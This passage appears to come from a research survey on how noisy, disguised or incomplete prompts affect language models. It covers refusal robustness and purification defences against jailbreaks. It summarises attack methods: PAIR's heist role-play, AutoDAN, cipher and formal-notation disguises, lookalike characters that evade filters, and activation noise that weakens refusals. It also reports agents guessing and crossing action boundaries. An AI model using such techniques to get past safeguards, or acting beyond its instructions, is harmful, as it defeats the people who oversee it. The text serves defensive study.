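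The errors included misspellings, the simplified phrasing of a language learner, and casual wording such as "pls". At the strongest setting for realistic misspellings, "Translate this" became "Tranzlate dhiss". For each type of error, the researchers calculated the correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means quality fell steadily as the damage grew, and one near 0 means no consistent trend.

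| Type of error | Correlation, averaged over the four prompts |
|---|---|
| Random character substitutions | 0.77 |
| Phonetic misspellings | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with realistic misspellings | 0.65 |
| Realistic misspellings | 0.49 |
| Learner phrasing with realistic misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learner phrasing | 0.18 |

These figures measure how consistently errors lowered quality, but not by how much, because a tiny loss that grows in step with the damage also gives a correlation near 1. Schmidtová and colleagues report that most realistic errors affected quality less than the choice of which of the four prompts to start from. The effect of errors also varied by prompt. Realistic misspellings had no consistent effect with one short prompt (a correlation of −0.01), while learner phrasing tended to improve the translations with another (−0.67).

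When scores fell, the translation itself had often changed little, but most models had become worse at following the rest of the instruction. They added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language. A person can ignore an extra sentence, but a program that inserts the output into a web page would publish it. The main automatic quality score also missed some failures, because a Russian translation could score highly when the prompt had asked for Ukrainian.

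The models could often translate a passage even when random substitutions had made the instruction unreadable to a person, though some copied the garbled text, treated it as a cipher or asked what the user wanted. Two language names followed by a passage in the first language are enough to suggest the task, and the models had probably seen many texts in that format during training. The format would not help a model recover a less predictable instruction, such as "leave the product names in English". If that instruction became unreadable, a model could translate the passage well and still break the rule.

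### Noise in maths problems

Noise does more harm in maths problems, because one misread number or relation can change the answer. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-30B, an open model, on *GSM8K*, a standard set of grade-school word problems. With extended reasoning switched off, the model answered 48% of the problems correctly when 30% of the words contained typos, 30% when half did, and 12% when 70% did.

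A model can score low on damaged text that it is able to read. In another test, the same model was given problems with extra characters injected into them. It answered 44% correctly on its own, 68% with an additional instruction in the prompt, and 79% with a worked example. The noise was of the same kind in all three cases, so the model was capable of much higher accuracy than 44%. Scores like these therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a different system prompt could change them a great deal.

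The effect of noise also depends on the model. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered grade-school maths problems to resemble the messy input of real users. The noise lowered the accuracy of open models, including some from the Llama and Qwen families, while closed commercial models were more robust. The figures for Qwen3-30B may therefore not apply to the best current systems, though these may still lose some accuracy.

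Inserting punctuation is a useful test because it leaves every word and number in place. In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) added this noise to problems from GSM8K and a simpler arithmetic collection. All the models they studied did worse as the noise increased. The additional errors were therefore failures to use information that was still in the prompt.

Errors are harder to interpret when they follow the addition of irrelevant details. Suppose a question asks what 12 pencils cost and mentions that three are broken. The expected answer may include all 12, but a solver could reasonably assume that nobody pays for broken pencils. The added detail has then changed the problem, and a different answer isn't clearly a failure to recover the intended question. Researchers have to remove such cases before they can treat the remaining errors as evidence that noise confuses a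 model.

### Typos in harmful requests

The intended response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful questions with realistic changes such as typos and paraphrases. The changes made refusal less likely in some cases and more likely in others, and sometimes a model gave an unsafe answer to the original question but refused the altered one.

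An average refusal rate can hide such changes. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. If typos turn five refusals into harmful answers and five harmful answers into refusals, the refusal rate is still 90%, but the model's behaviour has changed on ten requests. Testers therefore need to compare each damaged request with its clean version and count both kinds of change.

Deliberately adding noise to prompts stopped most of the brittle jailbreaks in Robey and colleagues' experiments, but it made Vicuna refuse another attack less often in Chen and colleagues' tests. Noise can disrupt the part of a prompt that makes an attack work, or the part that would have led the model to refuse.

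### Noise inside the network

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added noise to a model's internal vectors rather than to its prompts. Each time the model ran, they added independent random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to the vectors at every layer. They gave the model harmful instructions and used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the responses as safe or unsafe. They ran the experiment 12 times at each noise level.

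| Model | Unsafe responses without noise | Unsafe responses at the strongest noise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 19% (after a peak of 26%) |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

According to the paper's summary, noise raised the rate of harmful output "by up to 27%". The figure is in percentage points and roughly matches the result for Gemma 2B, whose rate rose by 26.4 points to about six times its original level. The largest rises in the full results were about 30 points, for the two Llama models.

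Shahani and Scheutz chose the noise levels separately for each model, looking for a range that changed its behaviour but left its text readable. The results therefore show that refusals can fail before a model becomes incoherent, but not how often they would fail under any disturbance that occurs in use. The table also doesn't allow a fair ranking of the models, because the strongest noise for Gemma 2B was about 27 times as large as for Llama 3. Llama Guard 2 may also have labelled some confused text as unsafe, although the researchers checked responses by hand to limit this.

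Typos disturb a model much less widely than this noise, which reached every position at every layer. In David and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a typo soon faded at later positions. The noise experiment is therefore better evidence about how firmly training had established refusals than about the effects of misspelled requests.

The researchers also argue that noise leaves a model's reasoning largely intact, which would make refusals unusually fragile, but their results only partly support this. They tested a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B on 15 competition maths questions. Averaged over five runs, it solved 4 questions without noise, 1.8 at a noise level of 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008. At those levels, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to only 1.8% and 8.8% of harmful instructions. The comparison is rough, because the two models had different training and the maths test was small,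 but maths accuracy seems to have broken down at lower noise levels than refusals did. The claim about reasoning refers mainly to the outline of the solutions, which often stayed sensible while the arithmetic went wrong.

One model, Qwen2.5 7B, went from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output without giving harmful help in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with rewards for harmlessness made its refusals more robust. However, Qwen2.5 also differed from Qwen2 in its architecture and had more than twice as much pretraining data, so comparing the two models can't identify the cause.

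### Why a harmless answer is ambiguous

The tests of refusal described so far count harmful responses, so they can't distinguish a model that declined a request from one that misunderstood it, answered a different question, or never responded because of the provider's filter. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by reporting a second figure alongside the attack success rate.

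The understanding rate is the share of responses that identify the tested request and treat it as the request to answer. Refusals that show awareness of the task count, as do safe alternatives. A response that translates the request or analyses its wording doesn't count, even if it gets the meaning right. Blocked and empty responses count as not understood and not harmful.

Jiang and colleagues adapted 105 harmful tasks from standard safety tests and gave each one to six models in plain English and in several disguised forms. Another language model scored the responses. Two of the disguises had the same attack success rate against GPT-4o.

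| Form of the request | Understanding rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| A constructed language with a very small vocabulary | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| A cipher | 96.2% | 2.9% |
| Text drawn with characters | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| Formal notation | 94.3% | 52.4% |

Both 2.9% rates represent three harmful responses out of 105. With the cipher, GPT-4o understood 101 requests, so it almost always declined to help with a task it had recognised. With the constructed language, it understood only 16. If the three harmful responses were all to requests it had understood, it gave harmful help with 19% of the requests it understood in the constructed language, compared with 3% for the cipher. The numbers are too small to establish a difference in safety, but the low rate in the constructed language is weak evidence of the model's willingness to refuse.

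Models can understand a harmful request written in formal notation and still fail to refuse it. GPT-4o nearly always recognised the task but gave harmful help in more than half of the cases. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each understood almost 90% of the requests, and attacks on them succeeded 56% and 50% of the time, respectively.

The third kind of harmless result was a blocked or empty output, which every cipher request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced. These requests caused no harm, as the operator wants, but the outputs don't show how either model would have responded.

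Jiang and colleagues ran the six models between late February and early May 2026, using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The developers have since released successors to at least five of them: GPT-4o, the two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The percentages may not apply to the newer models, but the ambiguity affects any test that counts only harmful outputs.

The understanding rate also depends on who judges the responses. Two of the researchers independently judged those in the constructed language. For GPT-4o, they found rates of 21.0% and 13.3%, close to the automatic judge's 15.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash, they found 41.9% and 44.8%, far below the automatic judge's 72.4%. For Qwen3-Max, they found 24.8% and 6.7%, differing from each other as well as from the automatic judge's 41.0%. GPT-4o's low rate in the constructed language therefore seems reliable, but the rates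 for some other models don't. The researchers didn't check the cipher results this way.

The scoring rules also differed between forms. A bare refusal of a plain English request counted as understanding, because the request was clear, but a refusal in the constructed language had to name the task to count. Part of the drop from 100% to 15.2% may therefore come from this difference in scoring.

Even the language of the response affected the scores. For requests in one language with little training data, Jiang and colleagues translated GPT-4o's responses into English before scoring them. The share that the judge marked as recognising the task rose from 51.4% to 96.2%.

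### Making compressed requests clearer

Jiang and colleagues tested how clarity affects understanding by rewriting the constructed-language requests in English at three levels of explicitness, adding no details that the compressed wording didn't support. In one harmless-looking example, the vaguest version describes giving money to "a local land-ruling person" to get something, while the clearest uses the word "bribe".

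| Model | Understanding rate, vaguest version | Understanding rate, clearest version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 99.0% | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 90.5% | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.4% | 93.3% | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 94.3% | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.9% | 98.1% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.8% | 99.0% | 15.2 |

Understanding improved in every model, and none of the gains is likely to be due to chance. Attack success rates had no common trend across models. The bribery example suggests why. A clearer request is easier to carry out, which should raise the rate of harmful help, but the wrongdoing is also easier to recognise, which should lower it. The balance between these effects could differ between models. The experiment doesn't separate them, so this explanation is a guess.

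Cleaning up a prompt before a model answers should help the model understand what the user wants, but these results aren't enough to predict whether it will generally make the model's responses safer or less safe.

### Changing the wording of a request that models understand

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked whether wording still affects refusals once a model has understood the request. Their test, RiskCueBench, contains 120 high-risk intentions in categories such as privacy intrusion and sabotage. Each appears in an abstract form and in a more specific form, which adds context such as a role or a setting but no usable instructions. (Two further versions add an explicit sign of risk.)

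Each model processed every prompt twice. In one run, it had to state the action, object, goal, context and format of the request, and passed if it got the main intention right. In the other, it answered as an ordinary assistant. Across the 25 models, there were 3,000 pairs of abstract and specific requests, and the model passed on both forms in 2,335 of them.

Among those pairs, the refusal rate was 17.5 percentage points lower for the specific form (95% interval 6.8 to 30.8). Across all 3,000 pairs, including those the models had not understood, the drop was 16.4 points. Failed understanding therefore doesn't explain the drop. Adding an explicit sign of risk to the abstract form had no clear effect on refusals.

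The drop in the refusal rate was much smaller, at 6.4 points, under the strictest test, which required the model to identify both the context and the main intention in both forms. Only 766 pairs met this requirement, and the result was statistically inconclusive. Incomplete understanding might explain part of the main effect. The remaining pairs may also have come disproportionately from models or requests that were less sensitive to wording.

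Results also varied widely around the average. Refusals fell by about 70 points for Google's Gemma and by 6 or 7 points for the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families, and they hardly changed for OpenAI's open models. The 25 models included old systems such as Baichuan 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, as well as more recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, whose developers have also released newer versions. None were Claude or Gemini models. The average gives a small model from 2023 the same weight as a recent one, so it is a poor estimate of how current assistants behave.

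It's also unclear whether refusal was always the right response. Wang and colleagues give a sanitised example in which the model must judge whether a request for restricted records is risky. A model could give a helpful answer without helping anyone get the records. If many of the test prompts resemble this one, some of the lost refusals may have been unnecessary.

More responses that help with the harmful aim would be stronger evidence of a safety problem. The share of such responses rose by 10.7 percentage points for the specific form. One of the two statistical analyses strongly supported the rise, while the other fell just short of the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. Language models labelled the responses. People checked 400 records, chosen to include many borderline cases, and agreed with the labels on harmful cooperation about 77% of the time.

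The separate runs also leave open whether a model that can state the intention behind a request when asked also identifies it when simply answering. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring understanding from the response itself, but this measure is also indirect, because they have to infer understanding from replies that may be no more than a short refusal.

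## Whether models guess, ask or decline when a request is incomplete

Readers can often make out a garbled word but may have no way to recover a deleted one. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared these kinds of damage on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a tweet, choosing which type of disease a medical abstract described, and answering a question about a medical note. Joshi tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text, on the first two.

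The damage consisted of typos, words swapped for others that sound alike (such as "heel" for "heal"), or redaction, which removed words. In one example, redaction removed "icterus" and "life" from a question about a drug's effect on a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life". Each type had three levels, which gave 24 combinations of model, task and level.

| Type of damage | Score improved | Lost less than 5% | Lost 5% to 50% | Lost more than 50% |
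|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Redaction did the most harm, although the difference between it and the other two types was statistically small (about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1). Part of this difference may reflect the amount of damage, since redaction removed up to 50% of the words and the sound-alike swaps affected at most 30%.

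A model can score higher on a damaged prompt without recovering the lost information. One model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as describing a tumour, but the dataset labelled it a digestive disease. After Joshi altered words such as "cancer", the model gave the dataset's label, apparently because it had lost relevant information.

Joshi compared each response with the answer to the original text, so a model that asked for a missing word would score no higher than one that guessed wrongly. Other researchers have tested directly whether models notice gaps.

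### Questions that cannot be answered as they stand

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" as an example of a question on which a model should abstain, since it has no definite answer without the dog's weight. The paper counts refusing, asking a question, admitting uncertainty and answering only in part as abstaining. A good reply might explain the calculation and ask for the weight.

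AbstentionBench tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some were maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on one set of medical questions. Size made little difference, as the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 did about equally well on average.

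Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. After reasoning training, the models appropriately declined to answer 24% less often on average, and they also did so less often in maths and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer.

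Models may guess when a request is incomplete because of how developers reward them. If training rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess gets a reward and "the question doesn't say" gets none, so guessing is never the worse choice. In an open model released after each training stage, abstention fell after the stage that rewards checkable answers, which fits this explanation. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply during instruction tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues more broadly that models learn mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when a question needs clarifying.

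Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, ran a more controlled test by removing one necessary fact from maths problems. For example, nobody can work out how far a runner goes in a week without knowing the length of each sprint. A response counted as correct if it identified the missing fact and then either declined to answer or asked for it.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Correct on school maths (582 problems) | Correct on competition maths (58 problems) |
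|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 30.8% |

The comparison between Qwen2.5 and s1.1 is the most informative because s1.1 is Qwen2.5 with added reasoning training. s1.1 scored far lower than Qwen2.5 on school maths but the same on the small competition set. OpenAI's o1 did best of the six models on both, so reasoning training doesn't have to make models worse at handling incomplete problems. All six could distinguish complete from incomplete school problems to some extent, since none declined more than 1.4% of the complete ones.

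Missing facts also made reasoning models write much more. DeepSeek R1's average response to school problems grew from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 200. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the gap early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones.

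Simple instructions might help if models can already detect many gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more needless abstentions. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, so the exact rates are out of date.

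### Finding the right question

A model that notices a gap still has to ask for the right fact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked exactly one fact, along with a list of questions to choose from. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must find how many she has now, or y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1. The model should ask for x₀, the number she started with, because x₁ is already given. In general, the right question is about a value that the solver can't already work out and that, once known, determines the answer.

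Four leading models of the time chose correctly in 85% to 91% of school maths problems, but in only 27% to 50% of logic puzzles and 8% to 47% of planning problems, which involved stacking blocks from a partly unknown starting position. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the maths problems had 3.5 variables on average, while the logic puzzles had about 38 and the planning problems about 46. The harder problems were still solvable, since a standard search program that looked up to ten steps ahead chose correctly in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems.

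The models evidently had trouble recognising that a logic puzzle lacked a fact they needed, even when they could solve it with that fact. When Li and colleagues counted only the puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, scores rose by at most about one percentage point. On the planning problems, models also tended not to choose "not sure" when they had that option.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

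Guessing can do more damage when a model acts on its guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks such as setting access permissions for a directory. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and let it use tools. Altered versions of each task made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or removed them. A model succeeded only if it completed the original task and obeyed all the original rules, including any that its instructions left out.

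| What was missing | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Did both, if its questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. For the estimates in the last column, whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average on the complete task. This assumes that the user's reply would have supplied everything missing.

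The agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before, but every completed run broke a rule. The agents hadn't been told these rules, so this result measures the harm from losing a rule, which can also happen when a long-running agent shortens its history. The small estimated gain implies that they asked a question in only about 4% to 5% of these runs. An ambiguous rule was much better than none, with 46.6% of runs obeying the original constraints.

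Across all six kinds of incomplete task, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Each harness ran the same five models, so the surrounding software strongly influences whether an agent asks. Performance on complete tasks was also a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest when instructions were incomplete.

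*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents that manage software systems. The researchers kept the environment and the correct action the same, but varied how clearly the instruction stated the intent and the target, and how much damage a mistake could cause. Agents crossed at least one boundary on what they should have done in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would cause widespread damage.

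In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), agents had to consult a simulated user because requests were incomplete, impossible or needed confirmation. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of the 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8%, but this rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the information it otherwise had to obtain. Many of its failures therefore came from not getting that information.

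### Predicting failures before the model answers

A system could answer most requests directly and reserve questions and checks for the risky ones. This is called selective answering, and it requires estimating how likely the model is to fail. Garg and Beck estimated this from the model's internal state before it produced any output.

Their predictor is a linear probe, which calculates a risk score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, using learned weights. Its input is the vector at the last position of the damaged prompt, after the first layer. Unlike their cosine measure, it doesn't need the clean prompt, which a deployed system wouldn't have. They trained it on examples in which the model had either recovered the right answer or failed.

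Across five models, the probe had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.78, with averages for individual models between 0.749 and 0.797. This means the probe gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time. Reading slightly later layers gave only small and inconsistent improvements.

Garg and Beck then flagged the 10% of prompts with the highest scores. Depending on the model, this caught 16.4% to 33.4% of all failures, on average 2.6 times as many as flagging prompts at random. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged prompts led to failures.

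If a model received 1,000 damaged prompts, these averages imply that it would fail on roughly 260. The system would flag 100 prompts and catch 26% of the failures, or about 68. The other 32 flagged prompts would have been fine, and about 192 failures would go unnoticed. The limit of 100 flags explains part of this shortfall, since even a perfect predictor could catch only 100 failures. But the model would still fail on about 21% of the 900 unflagged prompts.

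The score of 0.78 may also overstate how well the probe works on individual prompts. Garg and Beck pooled prompts with different amounts of damage, which they did not do in their cosine test. Heavily damaged prompts fail more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the amount of damage.

More importantly for incomplete requests, Garg and Beck used only label-preserving damage, so the answer could always be determined. They also told the models to return only the answer, which left no room for a question. The probe might not work on a request that lacks a necessary fact, especially if the request reads naturally. Garg and Beck recommend it only when the prompts in use at least partly resemble those in training.

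When a prompt is flagged as risky, a system could request a cleaner prompt, run the prompt again or use a check that uses more resources. The right choice depends on why the prompt is risky. Another run might fix a misreading, but if a customer's account number is missing, the system has to look in its records or ask for it.

### When a question is worth its cost

The earlier example of an assistant deciding whether to delete drafts assumed that a question would settle the matter. Real questions often leave some doubt. Let p be the chance of failure if the model acts now, r the chance of failure after it gets a reply, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of asking. Acting now has an expected loss of pL, and asking first has an expected loss of c + rL. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

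(p − r)L > c

Suppose the chance of failure is 5% and asking carries a penalty of 1. A precise question might cut the chance of failure to 1%, and a vague one to 4.5%.

| Loss from a failure | Expected saving from the precise question | Expected saving from the vague question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Act now |
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | Ask the precise question |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5 | Ask the precise question, or the vague one if that is all the model can manage |

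The same formula applies to checking a file or a database, with c as the loss incurred by checking. If the model can't get a reply and no check would help, it should decline when the expected loss from acting is greater than the loss from leaving the task undone.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask more either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Their proposed training method rewards questions when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, which is close to rewarding a large p − r. A separate reward teaches the model when a request is ambiguous enough to need a question.

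Asking too often wastes the user's time and can make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied agents that could question a simulated user before starting a software task. As the agents asked more questions, their performance often levelled off or declined, because the extra replies added irrelevant or unusable information to the prompt. People who face constant questions may also start approving requests without reading them.

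Irreversible actions make L so large that asking is justified at a much lower risk. If a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question that fully settles the matter, the threshold is 0.1%. A predictor like Garg and Beck's is of little use at that threshold, because its ROC-AUC measures how well it ranks prompts, not whether a score of 0.1% corresponds to a real failure rate of 0.1%.

Any threshold based on estimated risk also fails when nothing in the request looks incomplete, as seems to have happened with the missing constraints in Huang and colleagues' tests. A rule tied to the action avoids this weakness. For example, an agent could ask for confirmation before every payment or permanent deletion, however clear the request seems. This adds one question per action, which is a modest burden if such actions are rare.

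## Reconstructing the prompt before the model answers

A system that can't ask the user to clarify, or shouldn't trust the reply, can try purification, which means rewriting the prompt to remove damage before the main model reads it. This could restore a legitimate user's garbled message or remove text that an adversary added to get past the model's refusal training. The experiments described here mostly concern adversaries, so they give more evidence about safety than about whether ordinary users get the answer they wanted.

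### Spelling and lookalike characters

The simplest purifiers normalise characters and correct spelling. Normalising converts different forms of a character to one standard form. For example, the Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but software treats them as different characters, so someone can hide the word "password" from a filter by writing it with the Cyrillic letter. A normaliser can replace such lookalikes with Latin letters and delete invisible characters. A spelling corrector then replaces suspicious words with their most probable originals, often using Bayes' rule.

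*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) lists spell-checkers among the add-ons that researchers have used to protect text classifiers. Spell-checkers suit attacks that change letters, but a harmful request in fluent English may contain no errors to correct. The main model also still has to decline a request for "somones socal secruity numbr" after the spelling is corrected. Fixed rules can also damage legitimate text, since replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one would ruin a question about a Russian word.

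### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence has a language model reword the prompt, and the main model sees only the new version. This works well against attack strings of odd-looking characters, which usually work only in their exact form and are unlikely to survive paraphrasing. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested the defence on three open models, Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca. With paraphrasing, the attacks succeeded on Vicuna and Guanaco about as often as harmful requests with no attack string. On Alpaca, they succeeded less often than those requests.

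Paraphrasing a prompt is less effective against attacks that work through meaning. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as an "experienced criminal mastermind" planning a heist. The paraphraser changed this to "accomplished criminal strategist" and "steal" to "pilfer", and GPT-3.5 still wrote the plan. In the paper's tests on Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the success rate of attacks using character strings from 92% to 16%, but only cut that of AutoDAN, an automated search that produces more natural text, from 96% to 70%.

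The paraphraser also takes the attacker's text as input, so an attacker can search for a prompt that still works after rewriting. Jain and colleagues concluded that existing search methods seemed capable of this, at least when the attacker had full access to the models. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that the attacks of late 2023 had trouble getting past paraphrasing. It still called for testing such defences with adaptive attacks and measuring how much the defences degrade a model's performance.

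### Inferring the request from a draft answer

Wang and colleagues' backtranslation method reconstructs the request from the model's answer instead of from the prompt. The main model first drafts an answer to the original prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise, a second model reads only the draft and guesses which request it answers, choosing the most harmful one if several would fit. The main model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too; otherwise, the user gets the draft unchanged.

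The method relies on the attacker having less control over the draft than over the prompt. In the heist example, the second model guessed "Steal from a high-value target", and GPT-3.5 refused. The request behind the attack was about stealing from a charity, so the guess was incomplete but close enough to trigger a refusal.

A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless request. To limit this risk, the system uses the main model to compute how probable the opening of that model's draft is, given the guessed request. If the average log-probability per token is below −2 (a typical probability of about 14% per token), the system ignores the guess and returns the draft.

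Wang and colleagues tested the defences on 50 harmful requests. PAIR refined its prompts either against the main model alone or against the whole system, including the defence. The table shows attack success rates.

| Main model | PAIR refined its prompts against | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Main model alone | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
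| GPT-3.5 | Whole system | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B | Main model alone | 36% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Whole system | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Main model alone | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Whole system | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

With paraphrasing as the defence, the attack success rate on Vicuna rose from 20% to 96% once PAIR could test its prompts on the whole system. Backtranslation had the lowest rate in every row (tied once with SmoothLLM), although it also did much worse on Vicuna when PAIR had this access. The absolute figures are probably too low, because GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 for harm and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

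Wang and colleagues did not test the complete backtranslation system against attacks that use a model's internal calculations, so stronger attackers might do better than the ones they tested. The method also works only if the main model already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, and it may fail if the draft is in a cipher that the second model can't read.

Backtranslation can't help a legitimate user whose prompt arrived garbled. It reconstructs the prompt only to check safety, so the user receives either the model's first draft answering the garbled prompt or a refusal.

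### Masking words and refilling them

Another approach removes some words and has a model guess what belongs in the gaps. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) did this with BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. MaskPure develops the idea for text classifiers, such as programs that sort news articles by topic.

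MaskPure makes several copies of the text and blanks out a random 30% of the words in each. A version of BERT with extra training on similar texts fills the gaps. The classifier then labels every copy, and the system combines the results by voting or averaging the probabilities. In Gietz and Kalita's example, an attacker alters a sports report to include the word "begun", which makes the classifier choose the wrong topic. After masking, refilling and voting, the system labels the report as sport again.

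The system treats every input this way because it can't detect which ones an attacker has changed. It also can't detect which word was altered, so a single altered word stays in about 70% of the copies. If removing that word were the only way to correct a copy's answer, the majority answer would still be wrong. The method must therefore also work by changing the surrounding words, presumably because the attacker chose the altered word to suit one exact sentence.

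Gietz and Kalita report that MaskPure gave classifiers up to 25% higher accuracy under attack than earlier methods did, on news articles and film reviews. It worked against both misspellings and swapped words, and the classifier didn't need to train on examples of attacks. But classification is an easy case for this kind of repair, because a sports report is still about sport if the refilled text names the wrong team. By contrast, if the purifier changes the name in "Email the contract to Priya", it changes what the user asked the assistant to do.

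### Adding noise and removing it

DiffTextPure applies a similar idea to whole prompts. Chen and colleagues used it as the repair step in two of the randomised defences that they tested against adaptive attacks. It works as follows:

1. The system alters each token with probability β, either blanking it or swapping it for a random token.
2. A denoiser reconstructs a plausible prompt from the noisy text. It can be a language diffusion model or an ordinary language model with instructions to restore the original.
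3. The main model, or a detector of harmful requests, reads the reconstructed prompt.

The added noise breaks up attack strings that work only in their exact form. In the tests against attacks, β was 0.25, so a 20-token string had only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of coming through this step intact. A ten-token request had about a 6% chance, so the noise nearly always damages the request too, and the system depends on the denoiser to restore it.

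By Bayes' rule, an ideal denoiser scores each candidate prompt by multiplying how common it is by how likely it was to produce the noisy text. The system can compute the second probability exactly for the noise it added itself. It can't do this for changes an adversary made beforehand, so it removes those only if they make the text improbable. It therefore tends to restore an ordinary request but not a string of odd characters. Chen and colleagues caution that real denoisers may not follow this rule exactly.

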